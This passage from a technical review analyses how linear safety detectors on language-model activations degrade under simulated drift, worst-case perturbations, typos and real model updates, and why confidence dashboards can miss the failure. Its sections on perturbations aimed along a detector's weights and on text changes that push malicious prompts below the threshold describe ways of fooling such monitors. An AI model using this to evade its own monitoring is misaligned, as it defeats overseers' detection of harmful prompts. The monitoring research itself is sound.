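In their signal-to-noise argument, Sahoo and colleagues give a typical score a size of 1 and its noise a standard deviation of 0.60 at σ = 0.02. In the normal model, with the threshold midway between the classes, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 and scores that average 1 in size has a within-class standard deviation of about 1. The noise is then about 0.6 times the within-class standard deviation, which lowers the AUROC to 0.81. At σ = 0.15, the strongest noise in the main series, the AUROC falls to 0.59.

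Elsewhere, the paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio near one instead of 2.79, which corresponds to a κ of about 1 and an AUROC of 0.77. With either ratio, the argument predicts a moderate loss at σ = 0.02.

The real weights might be much larger than the assumed ones, which would make κ larger too. But κ grows in proportion to σ, so the reported results can be compared with each other without knowing the weights. The paper reports a loss of less than 5% below σ = 0.01. Even if the AUROC had dropped by five points at σ = 0.01, from 0.85 to 0.80, κ would be only 0.72. At σ = 0.028, κ would then be 2.0 and the AUROC would be 0.68. Starting from 0.90 instead of 0.85, the same calculation gives 0.71. Both values are well above the 0.4975 that the paper reports.

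Given sampling error, the true AUROC at σ = 0.028 could be as high as about 0.52, which would require a κ of roughly 18. At σ = 0.01, κ would then already be above 6, and the AUROC would be about 0.56. Larger weights would therefore move the decline to smaller values of σ without making it abrupt. If noise of the stated kind is the only thing that changes, a detector with roughly normal scores cannot keep almost all of its performance at σ = 0.01 and fall to chance at σ = 0.028. The noise equation given by Sahoo and colleagues therefore does not produce the "sharp performance cliff" they describe.

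### Shifts and rotations

Without rescaling, a shared shift σv would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it adds the same number to every score. Rescaling divides each shifted embedding by a slightly different number, because the embedding's length depends on how far it already pointed towards v. At σ = 0.15 these lengths vary by about 0.5% from prompt to prompt. The weighted sum u·x is the contribution of the average embedding, u·μ, plus a contribution from the prompt's departure from that average. Standardisation normally cancels the first contribution by subtracting u·μ, which is the same for all prompts. After rescaling, the first contribution varies by about 0.5% between prompts, and this can matter because it can be much larger than the second. If u·μ is 20 times the within-class standard deviation of the scores, the variation adds a spread of 0.1 standard deviations, and the AUROC falls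 from 0.85 to 0.849. For the AUROC to fall to 0.51, u·μ would have to be more than 8,000 times the within-class standard deviation.

The partial rotation changes the order of the scores only slightly. At its maximum, σ = 0.15, it turns an embedding by 13.5° and moves it by 0.235. Spread over 896 coordinates, that is about 0.008 per coordinate, and the paper reports minimal degradation for noise up to σ = 0.01. Because the rotation also turns the mean of the embeddings, part of the movement is the same for all of them and does not affect their ranking. On average over random rotations, the rest affects the scores like isotropic noise with a σ of at most 0.008. If the detector still had an AUROC of 0.80 or more under noise with σ = 0.01, it should do at least as well under the strongest rotation.

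By contrast, Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced AUROC to between 46% and 52% at the maximum σ. Rotation had a slightly larger effect than the others, with a drop of 48.9% compared with 42.7% for noise, even though the noise was nearly twenty times as large per coordinate. They read the similarity of the results as evidence of "a fundamental fragility rather than sensitivity to a particular perturbation type". By the paper's equations, however, perturbations this different should have very different effects, so the similar drops point to some other cause common to the three runs.

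### How rescaling can ruin accuracy and leave AUROC intact

All three runs rescale embeddings to length 1, and under isotropic noise this rescaling can itself do damage. At σ = 0.02 the noise lengthens every embedding to about 1.17. Rescaling shrinks it back, which also shrinks the average embedding's contribution to the score by 14%. Standardisation still subtracts the full u·μ that the developer stored during training, so every score moves by −0.14 u·μ.

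If a detector has a starting AUROC of 0.85, a κ of 1, a threshold midway between the classes, and a u·μ of 20 within-class standard deviations, the offset is 2.8 standard deviations, enough to push nearly all scores below the threshold. The detector then catches about 3% of harmful prompts and flags almost no harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 51%, close to the paper's 51.7%. But its AUROC is 0.78, a little above the 0.77 in the table because rescaling also removes the part of the noise along the embedding. A new threshold would raise the accuracy to about 70%. If u·μ were negative, the detector would flag nearly everything, and its accuracy would again be 51%.

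A value of 20 is possible but not typical. For this detector, it requires an angle of at most 66° between the effective weights and the mean embedding, and two random directions in 896 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. The offset also doesn't explain the collapse under the other kinds of drift. At σ = 0.15, the shared shift changes the embedding's length by about 1%, and the rotation reduces its component along the original direction by about 3%, so both would produce much smaller offsets.

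### Possible reasons for the equal collapse

A mismatch in preprocessing could explain much of the reported pattern. If the code rescaled only the altered embeddings to length 1, for example, or standardised only the originals, the detector would receive vectors on the wrong scale whenever σ was above zero, and the kind of drift and the value of σ would matter little. This is consistent with Sahoo and colleagues' report that the AUROC dropped to chance at the first step above zero and stayed between 50% and 52% as the drift grew. However, they also report a small loss below σ = 0.01, which counts against this explanation unless those figures come from code that prepared the embeddings differently.

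The way AUROC was computed could also have contributed to the drop. If a program calculates AUROC from the detector's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores, the result on a balanced test set equals the accuracy. A misplaced threshold would then lower AUROC even if the scores still ranked the examples well. For this to have happened, the code would have to depart from the paper's formula, which uses the predicted probabilities, and the threshold would have to be misplaced under all three kinds of drift.

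Another possible cause is that the test comments changed order, so the altered embeddings no longer matched their labels. AUROC would then fall to chance at any level of drift. But reordering would not change the scores themselves, so an immediate drop in mean confidence would need a separate cause.

The perturbations may also have been larger than the equations specify, or the detector's scores may have been far from normally distributed. The published description is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and the cause may not be a programming error. Anyone with the scripts and trained weights could find the cause quickly, since u, τ and u·μ are easy to compute from a saved detector.

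### The worst direction

A perturbation of length ℓ moves the detector's score most when it points exactly along the detector's direction u, which moves the score by ‖u‖ℓ. Random noise of the same length in d dimensions moves the score by only about ‖u‖ℓ/√d, because nearly all of it is perpendicular to u and has no effect on the score. The ratio between the two is √d, or about 30 for 896 dimensions.

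Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this result for all classifiers with flat decision boundaries, including logistic regression. They showed that, with high probability, the distance an input must move in a random direction to change the decision is √d times the length of the shortest perturbation that changes it, up to a constant factor. They also extended the theorem to boundaries with small curvature. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d scaling for Gaussian noise and linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

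Their theorem covers an intermediate case, in which the perturbation is the most damaging combination of m randomly chosen directions out of d. To do the same damage as the worst-case perturbation, it has to be about √(d/m) times as long. When d is 896, that factor is about 30 for one direction and 10 for nine. A perturbation can therefore be harmful without being aimed precisely at the detector, if it has even a modest tendency to point in a damaging direction.

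The effect on AUROC depends on which prompts move in which direction. The detector in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.85 and a κ of 1 at σ = 0.02. Its effective weights have a length of 50 within-class standard deviations, so a perturbation of length 0.02 can move a score by at most one standard deviation. The table shows calculated results for four perturbations, each with a total length of 0.02 and therefore an angle of at most 1.1°.

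| Perturbation of total length 0.02 | Change in the scores, in within-class standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| random, drawn separately for each prompt | random, typically 0.03 | 0.85 |
| the same for all prompts, along the weights | all move by 1 | 0.85 |
| along the weights, harmful prompts only | harmful prompts down by 1 | 0.63 |
| along the weights, opposite for the two classes | harmful down by 1, harmless up by 1 | 0.35 |

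An AUROC of 0.35 means the detector tends to rank harmless prompts above harmful ones. Lowering it only to 0.50 would take a perturbation of length 0.015 in both classes, which is less than 1°. A 1° perturbation could therefore produce the figure in the abstract of Sahoo and colleagues' paper, but it would have to point along the detector's weights and move the two classes in opposite directions, and isotropic noise does neither.

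A shared change along the weights doesn't lower AUROC (second row), but it can still make a deployed detector miss many more harmful prompts. If all scores drop by one standard deviation, a detector with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate catches about 3% of harmful prompts instead of 19%. A shared shift of the same length in a random direction would hardly change the detection rate, because it would typically move the scores by only 0.03 standard deviations.

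For a linear detector, the worst direction is the same for every prompt, because u does not depend on the input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a short perturbation can change a decision when the score's distance from the threshold is small relative to the length of the weight vector. This condition does not involve the number of coordinates, so a backbone with more coordinates does not by itself make a detector easier to disturb, though it does increase the gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations of equal length.

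Evidence from images suggests that geometry may not fully explain the vulnerability of neural networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and found that worst-case perturbations became easier to construct as the number of pixels grew. They also found that each class of real images occupies a much smaller region than the standard geometric theories assume, and they leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible. Their findings concern deep networks that read pixels, so they provide little evidence about a linear detector on embeddings.

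### When random noise is safe

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, developed the comparison further and asked how often random noise changes a decision. For a flat boundary at a distance ε from the input, and random perturbations drawn from a ball of radius δ, they proved that the probability is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

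With d = 896 coordinates, random perturbations of up to ten times the distance to the boundary change the decision in at most 0.6% of draws. At thirty times the distance, which is about √d times, that limit rises to 30%, and random noise can change decisions often enough to matter.

Their experiments show the same contrast in neural networks. For pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, about 90% of test images had a small adversarial perturbation that changed the network's decision. Sutton and colleagues then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. At least one of the 2,000 changed the decision for only 2.6% of the images when the random perturbations were up to five times as long as the adversarial one, and for 41% when they were up to ten times as long.

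This theory makes a collapse look even less likely under random noise with a fixed *total* length. The drift experiment instead fixes the noise *per coordinate*, so the total length grows with √d, which cancels the protection that high dimension provides. Sutton and colleagues warn that perturbations with a fixed size per coordinate need separate treatment for this reason. On average, noise of σ = 0.02 per coordinate moves a score exactly as much as a worst-case perturbation with a total length of 0.02, however many coordinates there are.

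The theory also assumes that inputs lie some distance from the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a counterexample in which typical inputs lie very close to the boundary, and random noise changes decisions at a constant rate even in very high dimensions. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 has many inputs near the boundary. In the normal model, 23% of prompts are on the wrong side of a threshold midway between the class means, and many others are only just on the right side. Small random noise will therefore change some decisions in both directions, with little effect on the overall ranking.

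### Access to the embedding and access to the text

Applying a worst-case perturbation requires setting the embedding directly. Developers can do this in their own systems, and so can anyone who runs a copy of both the backbone and the detector. A model update also changes the embeddings directly, but nobody chooses the direction of that change based on the detector. Its effect could lie anywhere between that of a random perturbation and that of a worst-case one.

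People who can only write text cannot make arbitrary changes to the embedding, because the backbone computes it from their words. But the limits on perturbation length used above do not apply to them, since even a slight change of wording can turn an embedding by much more than 1°. The effect depends on the direction of the change, which they cannot control directly.

David and colleagues measured how far untargeted changes to text move embeddings. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, a single mistyped letter rotated the vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. About ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its initial size. A typing error ten tokens before the token that a detector reads rotated the vector at the detector's token by 3° to 5°. Closer errors had larger effects. In one short question, a few errors rotated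 the vector at the detector's token by 44°, compared with 31° for the simulated noise.

They then trained a linear detector of malicious prompts on the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on messages with about three typing errors each. The AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925. A large angle therefore does not necessarily lower AUROC much, presumably because most of the movement was in directions that the detector gives little weight.

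The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% fell much further, from 97.4% to 85.4%, even after the threshold was reset using the altered messages. The normal model accounts for most of this drop. The two AUROC values correspond to a d′ of 4.1 and 3.4, for which the model predicts true-positive rates of 96% and 87%. Independent noise with a κ of about 0.6 would cause the same loss of AUROC. When AUROC is close to 1, a drop in its third decimal place can mean a detector misses several times as many harmful prompts. David and colleagues also found that malicious messages fell below the threshold more readily than benign ones rose above it, so the typing errors did not act purely as random noise.

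These were ordinary errors, made without reference to the detector's weights, so the results set no upper limit on the damage that deliberately chosen wording could do. The worst-case formula does not give a useful limit either. At the angles that text can produce, the largest change in score it allows is many times the distance between the classes, and there may be no readable text that causes a change that large.

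## Why mean confidence stays high

A perturbation can ruin a detector's ranking of prompts and barely change its mean confidence. Mean confidence depends only on how many prompts get each score, while AUROC depends on which scores go to harmful prompts and which to harmless ones. A detector with a given mean confidence can therefore have almost any AUROC.

### The same scores with a different AUROC

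There are 70 ways to distribute the eight invented scores from the first section among four harmful and four harmless prompts. In all of them, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the detector flags half the prompts, but the AUROC ranges from 0 to 1. Only four of the 70 have an AUROC at or above the original 0.875, and the average AUROC across all 70 is exactly 0.5.

Randomly shuffling any detector's scores among its prompts gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful prompt scores higher, and after shuffling, the higher score in each pair is equally likely to go to either prompt. Shuffling does not change the histogram of scores, so anything calculated from it, such as the mean confidence or the share of prompts flagged at any threshold, also stays the same.

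Reversing the sign of every score has an even worse effect on the ranking. Each prompt keeps its confidence, because −1.8 is as far from zero as 1.8, but every pair changes order, so an AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.15. Every decision also flips. A detector that flagged 1% of traffic would now flag 99%, and its operators would notice immediately. But the flag rate would not change if the detector had flagged half the prompts, as in a balanced test set.

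These two operations show that no statistic calculated from the current distribution of scores can rule out that a detector is performing at chance level, although neither operation realistically models a backbone update. A team that had stored each prompt's old score could still detect the shuffle by comparing it with the new one.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines terms for this difference. A measurement is blind to a failure if it gives the same readings as in a healthy system and no other deployed signal reveals the problem. The blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable check exists but nobody has deployed it. A team that has only the distribution of scores is structurally blind to a shuffle. If it also has labelled prompts but hasn't used them, its blindness is incidental. The proof here comes from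 the shuffle, since the definition alone proves nothing.

### Why noise can raise confidence

The confidence of a logistic detector at the usual threshold depends only on how far the score is from zero:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−|score|))

Scores of 2 and −2 both give a confidence of 0.88. Suppose a harmful prompt has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. If noise adds 3, the score becomes 3.5 and the detector is right with a confidence of 0.97. If noise subtracts 3, the score becomes −2.5 and the detector is wrong with a confidence of 0.92. If both outcomes are equally likely, the noise raises the mean confidence to 0.95, but the detector is right only half the time.

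Sahoo and colleagues similarly explain that noise can flip the sign of a score without systematically reducing its size. Noise tends to increase the size because its variance adds to that of the scores.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a detector is perfectly calibrated if its scores equal the log odds that a prompt is harmful. In the normal model, these scores have a mean of d′²/2 for harmful prompts and −d′²/2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of d′ within each class. For an AUROC of 0.85, the means are ±1.07 and the standard deviation is 1.47. The table shows how several changes affect this detector when the threshold is a probability of 0.5. All values are calculated, not measured.

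| Change to the scores | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Decisions with confidence of at least 0.8 | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77% | 0.77 | 46% | 50% |
| noise, κ = 1 | 70% | 0.80 | 56% | 50% |
| noise, κ = 3 | 59% | 0.89 | 77% | 50% |
| noise, κ = 10 | 53% | 0.96 | 93% | 50% |
| harmful prompts down by one standard deviation | 58% | 0.75 | 41% | 31% |
| harmful down and harmless up by one standard deviation | 39% | 0.74 | 36% | 50% |
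| random shuffle | 50% | 0.77 | 46% | 50% |
| signs reversed | 23% | 0.77 | 46% | 50% |

As the noise grows, the detector becomes more confident and less accurate. At κ = 10, when its AUROC is 0.54, it is 96% confident on average and right 53% of the time.

When a detector separates the classes well, noise at first lowers its mean confidence slightly, because few scores start near zero and some confident scores move closer to it. For a calibrated detector with an AUROC of 0.99, mean confidence goes from 0.95 without noise to 0.94 at κ = 1 and back to 0.95 at κ = 3, while accuracy falls from 95% to 88% and then to 70%. A good detector's failure can therefore be harder to notice from its mean confidence than a mediocre one's, because noise makes some of its scores more confident and others less, and the two effects nearly cancel.

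The two worst-case perturbations in the table lower confidence only slightly. They move scores towards and then past zero, so a harmful prompt that starts just above the threshold can end up a similar distance below it. Moving both classes in the wrong direction by one standard deviation lowers accuracy by 38 points and mean confidence by 3 points. The two perturbations have a total length of only 0.02, as described in the previous section, yet reduce the AUROC to 0.63 and 0.35.

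### What a dashboard would show

Average confidence, the share of confident decisions and the share of flagged prompts are all easy to compute on live traffic. A shuffle leaves all three unchanged. Isotropic noise raises the first two, which a team could easily mistake for an improvement. An alarm that goes off only when confidence falls would not go off in either case.

Each of the three readings can still reveal some failures. In the two-sided worst case, the share of confident decisions falls from 46% to 36%, a clearer signal than the 3-point drop in mean confidence. The flag rate is informative when the developer has set the threshold for few false alarms. If the false-positive rate starts at 1%, noise with κ = 1 raises it to about 5%, which increases the number of flagged prompts.

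Failures on harmful prompts are much harder to see in live traffic than in a balanced test set. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, these prompts can change the mean confidence by at most 0.0005, because each confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. The flag rate is hardly more helpful. A detector that flags 1% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones flags 1.09% of this traffic. If it then misses every harmful prompt and treats harmless ones as before, it flags 1.00%. That difference is measurable with enough traffic, but an ordinary change in what users ask about could easily cause a larger one.

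Confidence also discards most of the information an embedding could give about a change. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that an image classifier's confidence is a single number, so near any given input it responds to only one direction in the space of internal vectors. If those vectors have 768 coordinates, confidence is locally insensitive to the other 767 directions. In a logistic detector, a movement of any size perpendicular to the effective weights changes neither the score nor the decision. Such a movement does not harm the detector by itself, but it may indicate that the backbone has changed in other ways too. In 382 of the paper's 385 test conditions, combining confidence with a measure of how unusual the internal vector was separated right from wrong decisions at least as well as confidence alone.

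### The reported fall from 0.85 to 0.73

Sahoo and colleagues report a final mean confidence and accuracy that differ by 21.3 points, which is consistent with their calibration error of 22.6%. But added noise does not explain why confidence fell.

In the normal model, a detector that starts with an AUROC of 0.85 and a mean confidence of 0.85 has scores with a standard deviation of about 2.6 within each class, compared with 1.47 for the calibrated detector. Noise would raise its mean confidence to about 0.88 at κ = 1, 0.94 at κ = 3 and 0.99 at a κ of roughly 18, where its AUROC would fall close to chance.

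Rescaling the noisy embeddings to length 1 shrinks the scores and can lower confidence. At σ = 0.028, where the paper already reports a collapse, rescaling divides the embedding by 1.3. Mean confidence would still be about 0.78 even if the classes then overlapped completely and the noise added nothing to the spread.

At σ = 0.15, rescaling divides the embedding by 4.6, and a mean confidence of 0.73 is possible only if the embeddings vary at least twice as much along the detector's direction as along an average direction. Such a detector is unusually resistant to noise. Its κ at this σ would be about 2.3 and its AUROC about 0.66, still well above chance.

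Rescaling can also raise confidence. In the previous section's example, where rescaling moved nearly all scores below the threshold, a calibrated detector's mean confidence would rise from 0.77 to about 0.95. Its flag rate would fall from 50% to about 2%, so the failure would be obvious on a balanced test set.

The normal model produces the reported figures only if the scores lose their relation to the labels and also shrink to a little over half their original size. Isotropic noise followed by rescaling does not do both. An error in preprocessing might, since input vectors on the wrong scale can change the size of the detector's scores by almost any factor.

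The paper's other results on confident errors imply different changes in mean confidence. In the normal model, a detector at chance with a mean confidence of 0.73 makes about 34% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.8. The paper's comparison of the two backbones at maximum drift gives silent failure rates close to this, 35.2% for the base model and 42.1% for the instruction-tuned one. The headline rate of 72% would instead correspond to a mean confidence of about 0.87, which is no fall. One figure in the paper shows the confidence of wrong decisions approaching 1.0, which at chance level implies an overall mean close to 1.0 too, as under very strong noise. The paper therefore leaves it unclear whether a team watching mean confidence would have seen a fall, no change or a rise.

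If the fall to 0.73 is correct, calling the failure silent is also questionable. Confidence can vary only between 0.5 and 1, so the standard error of its mean on 2,000 prompts is at most 0.006, and a fall of 0.12 is at least twenty times that. A team that ran the same prompts before and after an update and compared the averages would notice. The failure would be silent for a team that saw only the 0.73 and considered it acceptable, or one whose traffic normally causes swings of that size.

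### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The case for monitoring confidence is stronger than these examples suggest, because even an overconfident classifier's confidence may fall when its accuracy does.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, turned this into a method called *difference of confidences*. The simplest version estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the drop in mean confidence from the known accuracy on the old data. If a classifier was 80% accurate and its mean confidence has dropped from 0.90 to 0.83, its estimated accuracy is 73%. They tested the idea on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new data included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, and accuracy on it was 23 points lower on average. A regression based on the difference in confidence reduced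 the prediction error by 46% compared with other methods.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. This method instead estimates accuracy on new data as the share of decisions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold using labelled data, so that the share of decisions above it equals the measured accuracy. If 80% of decisions on the labelled data are right and 80% have a confidence above 0.65, the threshold is 0.65. If only 70% of decisions on new data exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

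Garg and colleagues found that this method was generally two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. In one test, they trained a language model to classify comments directly, using Civil Comments, the collection in the drift experiment. The method's estimates of accuracy were off by about 7 points on average, compared with 11 points for both mean confidence and difference of confidences after a correction for overconfidence.

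Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, which compared these methods on 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks, including skin lesions photographed at different institutions. The average error was 4.4 points for average thresholded confidence, 10.4 for difference of confidences and 7.3 for mean confidence corrected for overconfidence. Adjusting each method separately for each class reduced the errors to 3.5, 9.8 and 7.1 points.

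A likely reason for this success is that blurred or unfamiliar images often lack the features that the classifier relies on. Their scores move towards zero, which lowers both confidence and accuracy. Noise added directly to an embedding moves the scores away from zero instead, so the accuracy estimates are too high. For the calibrated detector in the table, the true accuracy falls from 77% to 59% at κ = 3, but difference of confidences would estimate 89% and average thresholded confidence 91%. After a shuffle, both would still estimate 77%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

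Difference of confidences would do better on the figures that Sahoo and colleagues report. Subtracting the 12-point fall in confidence from the starting accuracy, estimated earlier at 77% to 82%, gives an estimated accuracy of 65% to 70%. That is well above the reported 51.7%, but low enough to justify an investigation.

### The assumption behind the estimates

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every change in the data. Even a developer who knows everything about the old labelled data and the distribution of the new inputs cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without a further assumption that fixes how likely each label is for each new input. Otherwise, the same inputs could have different labels, and the classifier's accuracy would depend on which labels were correct.

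One common assumption is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. If the new inputs also stay within the range of the old ones, we can estimate accuracy on them by reweighting old labelled examples to match the new mix. The classifier's confidence may still become unreliable. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) concludes that covariate shift does not necessarily destroy calibration, and derives a necessary and sufficient condition for calibration under such a shift.

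A frozen detector takes embeddings as input, and a backbone update can change what a given embedding means. A vector that the old backbone produced mostly for harmful prompts may now come mostly from harmless ones, but the detector still gives it the same score and the same confidence. Confidence could still track accuracy after a particular update, but success on blurred photographs is weak evidence that it will.

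Even within image classification, the estimates tend to be least reliable when the true accuracy is low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared several methods across many datasets and found that they usually overestimated accuracy, and that the gap grew as the true accuracy fell. A method can therefore have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the few changes that cause a serious failure.

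The standard methods also do worse on rare classes. When Li and colleagues restricted one test set to the two classes rarest in training, the methods' average error rose to 27 points, and adjusting each class separately reduced it only to 22. Safety detectors may have the same problem, because their most important class is rare in live traffic.

Estimating AUROC instead of accuracy does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues estimated it by using the classifier's adjusted probabilities in place of the missing labels, with an average error of 9.2 points, or 6.0 with separate adjustments for each class. For a detector with two classes, this estimate again depends only on the distribution of scores, so it would stay the same if the scores were shuffled and would normally rise if noise spread them out. Li and colleagues state that performance cannot in general be determined from unlabelled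 data, and they recommend using a small labelled sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

Other methods, such as the one in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), compare the decisions of several classifiers. These methods use more information than one detector's scores, but their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the change.

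All these methods are for cases where the data have changed and new labels are expensive. After a backbone update, the developer often has an easier option, because the old labelled prompts keep their text and labels and only their embeddings change. Running 400 of them through the new backbone and the frozen detector estimates accuracy on those kinds of prompts with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, without assuming anything about confidence.

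## What real model updates do to frozen detectors

Several researchers have run labelled prompts through a backbone before and after an actual update and scored both sets of embeddings with the same detector. They found that quantisation does little harm. Fine-tuning often lowers AUROC, sometimes enough to make a detector useless, but none of these studies reports an update that brought AUROC down to chance. Many updates leave the ranking almost intact but shift the scores, so the old threshold produces far too many alarms or far too few.

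### Quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) makes the largest comparison. Its detectors are logistic regressions on the last token's vector, at six layers of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each detector recognises either harmful requests, high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts), personal information, or the unsafe prompts in XSTest, where safe prompts sound much like unsafe ones.

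Duan updated the models in up to twelve ways. Five are forms of quantisation and seven are fine-tunes with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A developer can apply the correction while the model runs or merge it into the weights beforehand. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a quantised model. The fine-tunes taught general instruction following, safe refusals or the removal of personal information.

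Each combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample is one *cell*.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
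| merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The 2,520 cells are not fully independent. Each combination of model, task, update and layer appears five times, with overlapping training samples, so there are only 504 distinct combinations.

Isotropic noise is the simulated counterpart of quantisation. For an initial AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95, the normal model predicts a loss of 0.002 to 0.006 at a noise ratio κ of only about 0.1 to 0.3. A drop to near chance requires a κ of about 18 or more. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a somewhat larger effect on a small model. Detectors on Qwen2.5-3B lost 3.6 points of AUROC under 4-bit quantisation and 2.3 under 8-bit, mostly at one of six layers. Detectors on the 7-billion-parameter version lost at most 0.3 points.

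Fine-tuning does more damage. Duan's median losses correspond to a κ of about 0.6 to 0.9, but many cells lost much more. It made almost no difference whether the developer applied the correction at run time or merged it into the model. Only three of 720 matched pairs differed in whether the detector lost 0.05 or more, so the change in the weights causes the damage.

The four kinds of detector differ widely. The next table pools all updates, including quantisation.

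| What the detector recognises | Median AUROC before | Median change | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| high-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| unsafe prompts among safe look-alikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

By these rates, detectors of personal information account for 179 of the 231 cells that ended below 0.70. They also started closest to that threshold. The same disturbance lowers a weak detector's AUROC more than a strong one's, but this explains only part of the pattern. In the normal model, a κ of 0.7 would lower AUROC by 0.048 for the first detector in the table and by 0.015 for the last, a threefold difference, while the measured medians differ seventeenfold.

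Duan suggests two further reasons but tests neither. Personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent in the narrow directions that make a detector fragile. Some of the fine-tunes also trained the model specifically on text containing personal information.

AUROC again understates the effect at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss of 0.024 came with a loss of 10 percentage points in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The 10-point figure is rough because the test sets contain at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

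### The information moves but survives

In 42 cells, Duan trained a new detector on the updated model's embeddings. The median new detector recovered 98% of the AUROC that the frozen one had lost. Shire and Kim got similar results on other models, where the median refitted detector matched the original's AUROC to within a few thousandths. The updated model usually still separates the two classes, but along a direction that the frozen detector does not use.

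The median recovery of 98% suggests that fine-tuning changes embeddings mostly in a systematic way, more like the simulated shifts and rotations than the simulated noise. A shift or a rotation changes all embeddings according to one rule, so a new detector can learn to compensate, whereas noise drawn separately for each prompt permanently destroys information. In the earlier example of a detector with one wide and one narrow coordinate, noise with σ = 0.02 lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.58. The best possible detector retrained on the noisy embeddings would reach only 0.73, recovering a little over half the loss. Duan's repair results, covered in a later section, also support the view that the changes are systematic, because a single map per layer restored every damaged detector he tested to a usable level.

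The studies report different amounts of damage. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and tested frozen detectors on XSTest. The detectors' average loss over six layers was 8 to 10 points of AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 to 8 on the 7-billion-parameter one. Duan's XSTest detectors, the most stable of the four kinds, had a median loss of at most one point under each of the three fine-tunes in the repair tests. A few layers with large losses would raise an average much more than a median, which may explain some of the gap.

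Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B caused a median loss of only 0.009, about a quarter of Duan's figure, and they don't explain the difference. The detectors differ in several ways that could matter. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts, averaged over tokens, chose the best layer for each model and used a penalty on large weights several hundred times stronger than the software's default. Duan trained on fewer than 600 prompts, read only the last token and included all six layers. Across Shire and Kim's released updates, the largest loss rose to 0.106 when they looked at layers other than the best one, and to 0.157 with the default penalty. Sahoo and colleagues read the last token and probably used the default penalty, so their detector design may have been comparatively fragile.

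### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Duan does not report how the false-positive rate changes if the threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim measured this on 16 updates whose old and new models are both public, using thresholds set for 1% false positives. They repeated two of the updates with a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in total.

In their terms, a detector *fails closed* if its false-positive rate at least doubles and *fails open* if the rate falls by at least half. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. Four of the ten are borderline, because their rates might not have doubled with a different split of the harmless prompts. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any cell. The table shows five of the cells.

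| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned stage | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
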